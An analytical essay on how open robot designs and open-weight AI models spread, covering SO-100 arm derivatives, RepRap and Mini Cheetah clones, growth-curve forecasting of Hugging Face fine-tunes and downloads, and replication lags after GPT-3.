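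Volunteers once kept this kind of record for 3D printers. Mueller maintained a database with a "derived from" column, and a surviving portion covers 98 machines from June 2013 to February 2015. Sixty-eight of them have at least one named ancestor, and about a quarter of those have more than one. A tree that allows only one parent per design would therefore omit much of hardware's history. Such records are also hard to maintain. Mueller closed the database to public editing after visitors kept accidentally damaging the data.

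### The SO-100 and its descendants

The GitHub repository for the SO-100, an open robot arm design, was created on 10 May 2024. A snapshot from that August, TheRobotStudio's *Standard Open Arm 100* (2024), lists the parts for two arms at $241. Builders usually want two because a person moves one arm, the leader, by hand while the other, the follower, copies it. The recorded movements are then used to train software that can control the follower alone.

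| Date | Design | What it builds on | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | SO-100 | no parent named | $241 in parts for two arms |
| February 2025 | LeKiwi | SO-100 | €230 in parts |
| Spring 2025 | SO-101 | SO-100 | $230 in parts for two arms |
| June 2025 | XLeRobot 0.2.0 | SO-101 and LeKiwi | $660 in parts |
| March 2026 | Untethered XLeRobot | XLeRobot | under $1,300 in parts |

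LeKiwi is a three-wheeled base that carries an SO arm. SIGRobotics-UIUC's *LeKiwi* (2025), a repository from a student group at the University of Illinois, dates from 4 February 2025, almost nine months after the SO-100 repository. Its contributor list includes Pepijn Kooijmans, whom The Robot Studio also credits on the SO-100 and SO-101, so LeKiwi is weaker evidence of how soon outsiders can build on a design.

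The SO-101 is an improved version of the SO-100 from the original designers. 3D Printing Industry's *AI and 3D printing from Hugging Face* describes wiring that no longer comes loose at the third joint and better-matched motors in the leader arm. The parts cost about $11 less than the SO-100's did in August 2024, but $9 of that saving came from cheaper table clamps, and motor prices hardly changed.

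XLeRobot combines two SO-101 arms, a LeKiwi base and an IKEA trolley into a mobile robot for household tasks. Version 0.2.0 came out on 13 June 2025. In March 2026, Shaw, Liu and colleagues published their own version in *Cutting the Cord*, with an onboard computer instead of an external one. The computer and a depth camera together cost $583, roughly the whole difference in cost from the basic XLeRobot.

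The third generation of SO-100 derivatives appeared about 22 months after the SO-100 itself. Along one branch, LeKiwi came nine months after the SO-100, XLeRobot four months after LeKiwi, and Shaw and colleagues' robot nine months after XLeRobot. These gaps are measured between publication dates, so the builders must have started earlier.

Clones and kits spread alongside the new designs. Seeed began selling SO-100 kits with twelve motors, according to CNX Software's *SO-ARM100 is an open-source AI robotic arm kit with LeRobot integration*. When the SO-101 came out, Hugging Face worked with three sellers, Seeed, WowRobo and PartaBot. Seeed charged $220 for the SO-101 motor kit and $35 for the printed parts, according to Halfacree's *Hugging Face Launches the SO-101*. If that kit covered two arms, as the earlier one did, buyers paid only about $25 more than if they had ordered every part separately,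 and they didn't need a printer. WowRobo began selling an XLeRobot kit for $579, without the battery or trolley, three months after version 0.2.0. RCDrone offers the wheeled base for $299 in its listing *LeKiwi Kit (12V Version) Mobile Base with 3D Printed Parts & Battery*.

Some sellers also changed the design. Vassar Robotics' *Launch HN* advertised a $219 kit that kept the SO-101's arrangement of joints but replaced important parts with sturdier ones and added two cameras. The *SO-ARM-Moce* team aimed for a stronger arm at $400 to $450. Seeed went further and designed the reBot, which costs less than $1,000 to build or $1,499 ready to run, according to *Seeed Studio Officially Launches the reBot Arm B601*. Vassar and the SO-ARM-Moce team promised to publish their changes. If they did, other people could build on the improved versions, which they can't do when a seller keeps its improvements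 private.

### ALOHA

In 2023, a year before the SO-100, Stanford researchers released ALOHA, a two-armed robot that people also operate through leader arms. Mobile ALOHA, which added wheels, and ALOHA 2, an improved tabletop version, followed in 2024. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of ALOHA at about €21,000, compared with €225 for a leader and follower pair of SO arms. Shaw and colleagues estimate $32,000 for Mobile ALOHA.

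ALOHA costs so much more mainly because it uses commercial arms, which builders have to buy whole. Its price is still low for a research robot, and the cheaper designs are not equivalent to it. XLeRobot's makers acknowledge its smaller workspace, with a reach of about 40 cm. Shaw and colleagues list a slightly higher payload for their robot than for Mobile ALOHA (1.0 kg against 0.75 kg), but they don't compare precision.

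Cadene and colleagues counted only 334 shared datasets recorded on ALOHA robots, compared with 9,126 from the two SO arms. But ACT, a control method that the Stanford team published with ALOHA, became the most commonly uploaded kind of model in LeRobot. Many owners of cheap arms therefore use software from ALOHA without owning its hardware. A record of which robot designs derive from which would not show this influence, much as the Hub's records omit FlashAttention.

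### Counting the robots

Nobody tracks how many SO arms exist. The only sales figure, from XLeRobot's website, is that WowRobo had sold more than 5,000 SO-101 arms by September 2025, around five months after launch. This figure is second-hand, and XLeRobot sells its own kit through WowRobo. It may also count leader and follower arms separately, which would mean about 2,500 working pairs. But it excludes arms sold by other sellers and arms people printed themselves.

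Repository stars are easier to find but can be a poor guide to how widely a design spreads. The SO-100 repository had 23 stars and 3 forks 90 days after its creation, while LeKiwi's had 390 stars and 49 forks after only 30 days. LeKiwi could draw on an audience that the SO-100 had spent nine months building. By September 2025, the SO arms had 17 times as many datasets as LeKiwi. Stars can also miss people who build or buy an arm without visiting GitHub. By about late 2025, the SO repository had 3,001 stars and 236 forks, fewer stars than the number of arms WowRobo reportedly sold.

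Datasets are better evidence that people are using their robots. Robotics datasets on the Hub rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, according to Hugging Face, and went from the 44th-largest category to the largest in three years. The number of robots can't have grown in proportion, because one robot can produce any number of datasets and one dataset can contain the work of many robots. Cadene and colleagues' figures show how much datasets vary. (An episode is one recorded attempt at a task.)

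| Robot | Datasets | Episodes | Episodes per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-100 | 5,161 | 78,510 | 15 |
| SO-101 | 3,965 | 58,299 | 15 |
| Koch v1.1 | 849 | 20,959 | 25 |
| Franka Panda | 588 | 926,776 | 1,576 |
| xArm | 74 | 450,329 | 6,086 |
| KUKA | 3 | 419,784 | 139,928 |

The first three are cheap arms whose owners tend to upload a small dataset for each new task. The others are commercial arms, and their datasets are mostly data from large research projects that other people converted to LeRobot's format. These conversions add to the dataset count without adding a new robot. Some datasets in the robotics category are recordings of cars, and another 2,370 in Cadene and colleagues' count have no robot listed.

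The number of contributors is probably a better estimate of the number of robots than the number of datasets is. By September 2025, about 2,200 people had shared some 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format, or roughly seven each. At that rate, the 26,991 datasets would come from about 3,700 contributors, though the average could easily have changed.

The same rough method gives 1,250 contributors for the SO arms, about half the number of pairs WowRobo alone may have sold. If both figures are roughly right, most owners had shared no recordings. They may have kept them private, used the arm for something else or never used the kit. Dataset tags therefore seem most useful for comparing similar robots. For example, the SO-101 accounted for 43% of the SO arms' datasets about five months after its launch, which suggests users moved to the new version quickly.

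### RepRap, a longer record

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, conceived RepRap in 2005 as a 3D printer that could print many of its own parts. The first well-known version, Darwin, appeared in 2007. By September 2008, people had built at least 100 Darwins, according to 3D Printing Journal. De Bruijn, writing around 2010, reported that the project was doubling every six months. At that rate, 100 machines would become 1,600 in two years.

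New designs took longer to appear in large numbers. Emmanuel's *RepRap Family Tree* gives a date for each design that volunteers could find. It lists about 9 from 2007, 5 from 2008, 10 from 2009, 40 from 2010 and just over 100 from 2011, with around 40 more from the first three and a half months of 2012. The list includes some low-cost printers that don't descend from RepRap, and volunteers were probably more likely to notice recent projects, but neither problem easily explains so large a jump after 2009.

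Simpler designs probably helped attract new designers. Make:'s *A RepRap Family Tree* (2015) traces the main line from Darwin to Mendel in 2009, which was easier to assemble, and then to Josef Prusa's simplified Mendel in 2010. An experienced builder could assemble Prusa's version in a weekend, and its printed parts took half as long to make. His i3 followed in 2012 and had even fewer parts. But MakerBot also introduced its first printer in April 2009, so commercial products may have attracted some of the new designers.

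The hope that 3D printers would multiply by printing one another was only partly fulfilled. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) describes a RepRap developer hand-delivering the acrylic pieces for one of the first Darwins in the United States. The writer's later printer had parts printed by Josef Prusa. Builders without a printer needed someone else's, and all builders still had to buy motors, electronics and metal rods.

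Most designs derived from RepRap stayed experimental. Fabbaloo's *The RepRap's Heritage* (June 2011) traced almost every low-cost 3D printer back to RepRap but listed only ten commercial product lines. The Prusa i3, a RepRap design, later became the standard choice, and by 2015 at least five companies sold variants of it. As with models on the Hub, builders produced many variants but mostly used a few.

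RepRap took over a year to reach 100 machines, while the SO-101 apparently reached thousands within months. RepRap itself may account for much of the difference, by helping to make 3D printers cheap and common. Its first builders needed 3D-printed parts when hardly anybody owned a printer. The Robot Studio could assume that SO-101 builders had access to a cheap one, and its list of suitable models includes one from Prusa's company, which grew out of the RepRap project.

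### Mini Cheetah, copied for sale

Manufacturers can copy even a complicated robot quickly if they expect to sell it. MIT News announced Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot that can do a backflip, in March 2019. By October, Hackaday's *MIT Mini Cheetah Made and Improved in China* (2019) had reported a copy for sale on the Chinese shopping site AliExpress for about $12,000. In *Mini Cheetah Clone Teardown* (2022), the robot's designer, Benjamin Katz, recalls that copies of the motor units appeared soon after Katz's master's thesis went online, and that copies of the whole robot followed within another six months.

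Katz later bought one of the clones and took it apart. Its feet were still squash balls on printed mounts, and its upper leg had three pieces where two would have been enough. Katz had carried the three-piece design over from an earlier device and dropped it in later robots. A quirk like this is stronger evidence of copying than a credit is, because an independent designer would have had no reason to include it.

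The manufacturer also changed the design. It cast the main structural parts in moulds, which makes sense only for a production run, and added protection against excessive current. It also added a cheap magnetic sensor so that the robot could detect the position of its legs at startup, whereas someone had to put the legs of Katz's original in the right position first. Hackaday described the source material as a video and some papers, so the copiers may have had to work out parts of the design themselves, which would make the robot partly a replication and partly a clone.

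But a shop listing doesn't show that the product works. Readers of the Hackaday article noticed there was no video of the 2019 robot walking, and one who had bought two of the motor units called their control boards useless. Katz's clone, from a few years later, could walk and do a backflip once its battery was charged. Listings are also poor evidence of how many firms are making copies. Katz found apparently identical robots from several sellers and couldn't tell whether one factory or several had made them.

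Researchers also adopted the design. By 2020, seven other groups were using MIT's open software for the robot, according to Di Carlo's *Software and control design for the MIT Cheetah quadruped robots*.

### Continuing somebody else's design

OpenScout is a wheeled outdoor robot, about half a metre across, that a team at the University of Lincoln created in 2021. Every year since, a new group of master's students has built and modified it. *OpenScout v1.1 mobile robot* (Krawczyk, Elbary and colleagues, 2025) describes what the 2025 group could reuse and what had gone wrong.

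The original design files were still useful. The students turned them into a simulated version of the robot by removing details such as screws. They also replaced the main control board with a cheaper, more powerful one that could run nearly the same software and didn't need a second battery. Both changes depended on editable files and code, because pictures and a finished program would have given the students much less information.

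The wheels were a bigger problem. They were a commercial product, and when the students checked the parts list, they found that the manufacturer had stopped making them. An open-hardware licence can allow closed components, so using these wheels didn't break the rules, but a newcomer could no longer build the robot exactly as published. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest replacing such parts with printable designs. A design file will stay available longer than a shop's stock, though the printed wheel may be weaker.

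The documentation was harder to update than the design. Before the first OpenScout was published, reviewers checked its build instructions, which had more than 100 steps. Changing the electronics made some of those steps wrong, and the students had not rewritten them all by the time they published, so version 1.1 remains a fork. Krawczyk and colleagues observe that many people want to design hardware but fewer want to check it.

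OpenScout is encouraging evidence that a design can outlast its first builders, but the later groups had advantages that outside builders would lack. Staff set their goals and could answer questions, and building the robot was part of their degree. Krawczyk and colleagues mention only one other fork, which shares an author with the original.

Most open hardware receives much less continued work than a commercial product. Bonvoisin and colleagues examined 105 relatively complex projects on GitHub and found a median of 123 changes to design files over a project's life, with a maximum of 7,522. An automotive development team can record more than 20,000 in a month.

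### What slows spread and what speeds it

Build times and costs differ greatly between designs. Krawczyk and colleagues compare OpenScout with an open rover from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and XLeRobot's makers publish figures for their robot and its arms.

| Design | Parts | Building time |
|---|---|---|
| Two SO-101 arms | $230 | 67 minutes |
| XLeRobot | $660 | under 4 hours |
| OpenScout | $350 | 6 to 20 person-hours |
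| Jet Propulsion Laboratory rover | $1,600 | 100 person-hours |

These figures come from people who know the robots well or have an interest in making them look easy to build. The times for the first two robots cover only assembly, so printing parts and waiting for deliveries would add days.

Prices also depend on where the builder lives. XLeRobot's makers estimate a price of ₹87,000 in India, which was about $1,000 at 2025 exchange rates and about 50% more than in the United States. In 2024 the SO-100's parts list had shop links only for the United States and Europe, so builders elsewhere had to find their own suppliers.

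Lack of skill may matter most after assembly, when the robot doesn't behave as expected. Shaw and colleagues found that the original XLeRobot's power supply couldn't handle both arms moving at once, which often shut down the onboard computer they had added. A beginner could easily mistake this for a software fault. The printed arms also bent under load. Increasing the number of plastic layers in their walls from two to four raised the force they could withstand by 67% and their weight by only 11%. Both problems are simple to fix once someone has found the cause, and other builders can now copy the fixes.

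Low prices clearly help a design spread, but other factors matter too. The Koch v1.1, another arm that works with LeRobot, costs about three times as much as the SO arms and has less than a tenth as many datasets. The price difference is only about €450, which wouldn't deter most laboratories. Publicity and convenience together probably account for much of the SO arms' lead, since Hugging Face helped design them and promoted them heavily, and several firms sell them as kits.

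Kits save builders the work of finding and printing parts, but they make a design's spread depend on a few firms. If WowRobo stopped selling the SO-101, anyone could use the published files to produce it. They would still need the same motors, however, and every version of the arm in The Robot Studio's parts lists uses motors from one series made by Feetech.

Shared software speeds up later robot designs as well as the first copies. LeRobot went from supporting three robot set-ups to eight during 2025, and a new robot can use most of the existing code if LeRobot already supports its motors. XLeRobot kept the SO-101's motor settings so that owners could move their SO-101 arms onto the new robot and keep using any control models they had trained. Upgrading an SO-101 and a LeKiwi to an XLeRobot cost $250, compared with $660 for building the whole robot.

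## Can the first weeks of spread predict the rest?

The usual way to predict how many derivatives a newly published model will have in a year is to choose a formula for the diffusion curve, fit it to the first weeks of data, and extend the curve. This works only if the early data fit one curve better than the others. Usually they fit curves with different ceilings, or final totals, about equally well.

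### Growth formulas

The logistic curve is the simplest S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀) / N₀) e^(−rt))

N(t) is the cumulative count at time t, N₀ is the count at the start, r is the growth rate and K is the ceiling. While the count is far below the ceiling, growth is almost exponential, and with r = 0.5 a month the count rises by about 65% each month. Growth is fastest when the count reaches half the ceiling, and then it slows. In this formula new derivatives come only from imitation of existing ones, so a model with none would never get any.

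Frank Bass's model adds a second source of growth:

dN/dt = (p + qN/K)(K − N)

The left side is the number of new adopters per unit of time. On the right, K − N is the number of people who have yet to adopt. The parameter p measures outside influence, such as a launch announcement, and q measures imitation, which grows with the share of people who have already adopted. Starting from zero, the cumulative count is

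N(t) = K(1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

With a ceiling of 1,000 adopters, p = 0.01 a month and q = 0.5 a month, growth starts at 10 adopters a month, almost all from outside influence. When 500 people have adopted, growth is (0.01 + 0.25) × 500 = 130 a month. At 900 it falls to 46, because only 100 people remain. If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic equation, with q as the growth rate.

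Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási published a third formula in 2013, for citations of scientific papers. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on Hugging Face*, applied it to the number of fine-tunes of a base model:

c(t) = m(exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. Here it gives the share of a model's lifetime attention that has already passed. Half of the attention has passed at t = e^μ, so a larger μ means a slower start. A larger σ spreads the attention over a longer period. The parameter λ, which Bhandari and colleagues call relative fitness, measures how attractive the model is compared with others.

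Differentiating the formula gives the growth rate, λ × (c + m) × (the attention a model gets at age t). Existing fine-tunes attract more fine-tunes, as in the logistic curve, but interest in the original model fades with age however many fine-tunes it has. The constant m lets growth start when a model has no fine-tunes yet. Wang and colleagues set it to 30, roughly the number of references in a paper, while Bhandari and colleagues set it to 1 because fine-tuning has no obvious equivalent.

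In this example, m = 1, λ = 5, μ = 1 and σ = 1, with t in months. After one month, ln t is 0 and Φ(−1) is 0.159, so the count is e^(5 × 0.159) − 1, or about 1 fine-tune. After three months, Φ is 0.539 and the count is about 14. After twelve months, Φ is 0.931 and the count is about 104. Φ can't exceed 1, so the count can't exceed e⁵ − 1, or about 147.

The ceiling depends only on λ (and m), so two models with the same λ end up with the same number of fine-tunes, even if one started much faster.

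### Why early counts don't reveal the ceiling

Suppose two logistic curves both start at 10 derivatives with a growth rate of 0.5 per month, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. After two months they stand at 26.7 and 27.1. Real counts couldn't distinguish them, because if uploads arrive more or less at random, 17 new derivatives could easily have been 13 or 21.

The table also has a third curve, with the higher ceiling and a slightly lower growth rate.

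| Month | Ceiling 1,000, growth 0.5 | Ceiling 10,000, growth 0.5 | Ceiling 10,000, growth 0.474 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| 4 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 66.2 |
| 6 | 169 | 197 | 169 |
| 12 | 803 | 2,877 | 2,282 |

By month six, a forecaster could tell the first two curves apart only by already knowing the growth rate, which in practice has to be estimated from the same counts. The first and third curves differ by no more than random variation for the first six months, but by month twelve one reaches 803 and the other 2,282. The ceiling affects the logistic curve mainly by slowing it down, so a forecaster can learn little about the ceiling from the data until the slowdown is visible.

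Bass's model has the same problem. In the example above, a ceiling of 1,000 with p = 0.01 gives 33.6 adopters after two months, and a ceiling of 10,000 with p = 0.001 gives 34.3. Early growth depends mostly on p multiplied by K, so a small, eager group looks much like a large, indifferent one at first.

The citation formula is even more sensitive, because λ is in an exponent. Adding 1 to λ multiplies the ceiling by about 2.7, but small changes in the other two parameters can offset the difference at first.

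| Months since release | λ = 5, μ = 1, σ = 1 | λ = 6, μ = 1.24, σ = 1.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 12 | 104 | 183 |
| Ceiling | 147 | 402 |

More precise counts would improve these forecasts only if the ceiling is already set when the forecast is made, and for AI models it may not be. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a model's downloads level off as better models come out. If so, the ceiling depends on when competitors release those models, and the first weeks of data contain no information about that.

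### What the citation formula could and couldn't fit

Bhandari and colleagues identified fine-tunes by their tags and model names, counted the new ones each month, and fitted the formula to each base model. They conclude that it describes most models reasonably well. Many of the curves in their plots pass close to the data, but the fitted parameters for the 50 models with the most fine-tunes are much less reassuring.

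The fit failed for ten of the 50 models. The software returned λ = 0.5, μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 for all ten, which were probably its starting values and would imply a ceiling of less than one fine-tune. The ten include Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-following version, four Llama 3.2 models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which were among the most popular models of the time. All ten came out between July and September 2024, so they had at most about seven months of data when the study appeared. Young, popular models like these are the ones a forecaster would most want to predict.

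Another ten have values of λ above 30,000. The largest is 528,071, for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3, which implies a ceiling with about 229,000 digits. The fit can still look good on a plot because the software matched the data to the very beginning of an enormous curve, and in effect found no levelling off to measure. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge both groups and say the formula needs adapting or extra constraints for unusual growth.

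Most of the other 30 fits imply implausibly high ceilings, although they look better at first. For 23 of them, the ceiling for a single model is above the 191,072 fine-tunes that Laufer and colleagues counted on the entire Hub. Qwen1.5-0.5B, for example, has λ = 21.2, which gives a ceiling of about 1.7 billion fine-tunes.

The cause seems to be μ, which is practically zero in 27 of the 30. Values that small suggest the software could not go below zero and stopped there. When μ is zero, half of a model's attention comes after t = 1, so the ceiling is roughly the square of the count at t = 1. A count in the tens of thousands can therefore give a ceiling of over a billion.

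The time unit also looks wrong. Bhandari and colleagues write that t is in months, but the values for Qwen1.5-0.5B would then give 6 million fine-tunes after a year, over three times the number of models of all kinds in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot. With t in years, they give about 41,000, which is high but possible, so the published parameters are probably in years. The ceilings are the same in either unit.

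Bhandari and colleagues also compared companies, using models with λ between 1 and 10. The number of fine-tunes per model differed between companies at two months and was more similar by twelve. That would fit the idea that early leads fade. But only two of the 50 most fine-tuned models have λ in that range, so the finding is weak evidence about the most successful releases.

A curve that fits past data well can still predict poorly. Bhandari and colleagues report no test in which they fitted the formula to only the earlier data and compared its predictions with the later data.

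### The DeepSeek-R1 forecast

Bhandari and colleagues published one forecast that others can check. From 20 days of data, they expected DeepSeek-R1 to reach 1.3 billion cumulative downloads within 75 days of its release in January 2025. R1 had 24.8 million in Lambert and Brand's table for 23 May 2026, sixteen months after release. The 75-day forecast was 52 times that total.

This apparent forecasting error may come from which downloads the study counted. Hugging Face publishes two download figures for each model, and they are easy to confuse. The field named "downloads" covers only the last 30 days, and a program has to request the all-time total explicitly. In *Model download statistics*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, an academic who had been collecting the 30-day figure every day asked why the "total" for one model had gone down.

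Bhandari and colleagues write that they recorded each model's "daily total downloads" from September 2024, and their website labels the series as cumulative, but they never name which data field they used. If they added up daily readings of the 30-day figure, they would have counted each download up to 30 times, and the correct answer on that scale would be much larger than R1's real total.

It still could not have been 1.3 billion. Even if all 24.8 million downloads had come in the first 75 days, counting each one 30 times would give only 744 million.

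Adding up daily readings of the all-time download total doesn't make the forecast accurate either. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) includes a snapshot of the Hub from 11 March 2025, when R1 was 50 days old and had 5.6 million downloads. The first 50 daily readings therefore add up to at most 280 million (50 × 5.6 million). The next 25 were each at most 24.8 million, so they add at most 620 million. The sum over all 75 days is thus at most 900 million, and the true figure must have been far lower.

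A counting mistake may have made the forecast worse, but it can't account for all of the error. R1 had 3.2 million downloads in the 30 days before the snapshot. At that pace, it would have reached about 8.3 million by day 75. That would make the forecast roughly 160 times too high if the study used real totals, and at least five times too high if it summed the 30-day figure.

A user who recorded Hugging Face's all-time download totals daily reports that some fell from one day to the next (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*). But a revision would have had to erase about 98% of R1's downloads to make the forecast right.

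A much simpler method, a straight line, would have predicted downloads well for a month. It would have done poorly over a year, though its error would never have reached a factor of 50. Subtracting the last 30 days from the all-time total in the March snapshot leaves 2.4 million downloads by day 20, or about 118,000 a day. At that rate, downloads would have reached 5.9 million by day 50, 6% above the actual 5.6 million. By May 2026 they would have reached 58 million, more than twice the actual total.

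### What the first week does tell

One model can't show how well early downloads predict later ones in general. Lambert and Brand give downloads at fixed ages for 14 recent models, which allows a rough check. Three of them had almost the same first week. (Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, makes the Kimi models.)

| Days since release | Kimi K2 Thinking | MiniMax M2.1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
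| 7 | 90,000 | 93,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 | 385,000 | 246,000 | 1.4 million |
| 60 | 732,000 | 323,000 | 5.6 million |
| 90 | 1.1 million | 372,000 | 10.4 million |

Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.1 had similar download totals after one week, so any formula that used only those totals would have given them nearly the same forecast. After 90 days, Kimi K2.5 had 28 times as many downloads as MiniMax M2.1. Daily figures from the first week might have helped, but a single weekend or news story can change the trend over such a short period.

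Downloads of the 14 models grew between 3.5-fold and 56-fold from day 7 to day 60, with a median of about 16-fold. For nine of the models, growth was within 25% of the median. Multiplying the first-week total by 16 would therefore have predicted the day-60 total fairly well for most models but very badly for a few.

Waiting longer makes growth easier to predict. From day 30 to day 60, the same models grew between 1.3-fold and 4-fold, with a median of 2.3. Waiting a month reduces the gap between the slowest and fastest growth from sixteenfold to threefold, partly because less time is left to predict.

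These ranges are probably too narrow for releases in general. Lambert and Brand chose the 14 as notable recent models, and four belong to the Qwen3.5 family. Even the least popular had 323,000 downloads after 60 days, so the sample includes no real failures. Smooth growth can also end abruptly, as it apparently did for DeepSeek V3.2, one of the 14, when its downloads jumped after day 90.

### A fair test

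For a convincing test of a forecasting method, researchers would choose the releases before anyone knows how widely they will spread. Bhandari and colleagues' table covers the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, so every model in it succeeded. A forecaster who learns only from such models will expect every model that starts well to keep spreading. A better sample would be every base model that a fixed list of organisations released in a given half-year, including those nobody fine-tuned.

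Random uploads would be a poor sample for the opposite reason. Many go almost unused, so a method that always predicted almost no spread would score well. It seems better to forecast both the chance that a release passes some threshold, such as 100 fine-tunes in a year, and the number it will reach if it does.

The forecaster would then fit the method using only data from, say, the first 30 days, and score its predictions against the actual counts at 90, 180 and 365 days. Any choices that need later data, such as which formula to use or how far to let its parameters vary, should be made using older releases. A count by a fixed date is a better target than the curve's ceiling, because the count will eventually be known, while a curve that looks flat may start rising again.

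Testing a forecast that uses only early data requires copies of the Hub's data saved at the time of the forecast, with a note of which download figure they contain. The count a forecaster would have seen at 30 days can't be reconstructed from today's Hub, because entries have been deleted and parent tags added since then.

Forecast errors should be measured as ratios because releases differ so much in size. If a model gets 100 fine-tunes, a forecast of 200 is then as wrong as a forecast of 50, and missing by 1,000 matters more for a small release than for a large one. Adding one to both the forecast and the actual count keeps the ratio defined for models with no fine-tunes. The worst errors should be reported alongside the typical error, because an average can hide a very wrong forecast like the one for R1.

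Each method also needs to be compared with simple baselines. One extends the current daily rate in a straight line. Another uses the median growth of earlier releases between the same two ages, as in the sixteenfold figure above. A formula with three parameters is worth using only if it predicts better than both on releases not used to fit it. It might do so over a year, because a straight line doesn't account for fading interest, even if it does worse over a month.

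Forecasts should give ranges rather than single numbers, because a laboratory would plan differently for a release that might reach 500 derivatives and one that might reach 50,000. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside the 80% ranges. For example, dropping the slowest and fastest of Lambert and Brand's 14 models leaves growth of 8-fold to 38-fold between day 7 and day 60, so a new model with 100,000 downloads in its first week would get a range of 0.8 to 3.8 million by day 60. Kimi K2.5 had that many downloads in its first week and reached 5.6 million, above that range. Some misses are expected with 80% ranges, but a method whose ranges miss half the time is overconfident. The score should also penalise wide ranges, because a method could reach 80% by making its ranges too wide to be useful.

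Much of the data for a first test already exists. The ten popular models that Bhandari and colleagues could not fit have been public since 2024, which is long enough to score one-year forecasts. Daily records like Lambert and Brand's cover everything released since July 2025.

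## How long does it take others to rebuild what was withheld?

Counts of derivatives measure how a model spreads once its weights are public. If the developer withholds the weights, the figure to forecast is the replication lag, the time until others build something comparable. The lag for a single model can vary several-fold depending on the start date used, how good the rebuilt model must be, and whether it must be publicly available.

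### The models that followed GPT-3

The main historical dataset comes from Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3 for Rethink Priorities. Cottier researched nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and surveyed others up to September 2022. Thirteen models counted as "GPT-3-like", meaning they predict text, use all their parameters for every prediction, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

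The table includes PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, which don't meet that definition, and leaves out second models from Google and DeepMind. Most of the training dates are Cottier's estimates.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Announced | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and Chinese partners | October 2020 | April 2021 | worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | better |
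| HyperClova | Naver | May 2021 | May 2021 | possibly equal |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | August 2021 | similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 | October 2021 | better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | July 2021 | October 2021 | probably similar |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | September 2021 | December 2021 | probably similar |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 | better |
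| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | by August 2022 | August 2022 | probably better |

Only Meta and EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3, and EleutherAI lacked the computing power to go beyond 20 billion parameters. Most other developers of GPT-3-like models did what Cottier calls incremental research, in which a developer changes an existing method slightly for a comparable or better result. For example, Google's PaLM was three times the size of GPT-3, and Yuan 1.0 was built for Chinese. They produced nine such models before Meta's OPT-175B and made none of the weights widely available.

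OPT-175B made open publication the main route to access. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 researchers were eligible to download it, whereas the core teams that built the models in the detailed case studies had 73 members in total.

### When the clock starts and stops

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. DeepMind finished a better model seven months later but didn't announce it for another year, so the first comparable model announced was HyperClova, 12 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta's OPT-175B followed at 23 months, but only approved researchers could get the weights. BLOOM, which anyone could download, came out about two months later.

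The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before the paper appeared. If so, DeepMind was about 14 months behind rather than seven, measured from the end of one training run to the end of the other. That is the better measure of a technical lead, but the time from announcement to public release is more useful for estimating how long withholding weights keeps them from the public.

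The hardest part of measuring replication time is deciding which models count as comparable. Cottier required a replication to have the same architecture as the original and to score within 2% of it on the same tests. Meta's OPT-175B only just qualified as a replication of GPT-3, scoring about 2% worse on average across 14 tests. Cottier chose the 2% threshold partly because Meta had described the two models as comparable, so meeting it is less convincing evidence that they are.

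In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. If neither counts as an equivalent, Meta's LLaMA, from February 2023, is a good candidate for the first widely shared one. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. Using LLaMA would make the lag about 33 months instead of 23.

### What slowed the work and what sped it up

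Cottier concluded that computing cost was the biggest obstacle, and estimated that it made up 87% of combined spending on computing and salaries (90% interval 64% to 98%). *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) later estimated the costs of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra more carefully. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, or 19% to 33% without employee equity. The earlier estimate included only salaries, so the figures without equity are the fairer comparison, and they leave 67% to 81% for hardware and energy. Computing was still the largest cost, but 87% was probably too high.

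The two studies disagree much more about the total. Rethink Priorities put all the computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, at $49 million, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million. The later paper puts the hardware cost at about $4 million. It counts only the value the chips lost during the project, while the earlier estimate relied on rental prices. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices give costs about twice as high on average, so the difference in method explains only part of the gap. The disagreement casts doubt on the earlier study's finding that Meta's final training run cost a seventh of OpenAI's ($1.7 million against $12 million), although Meta's newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

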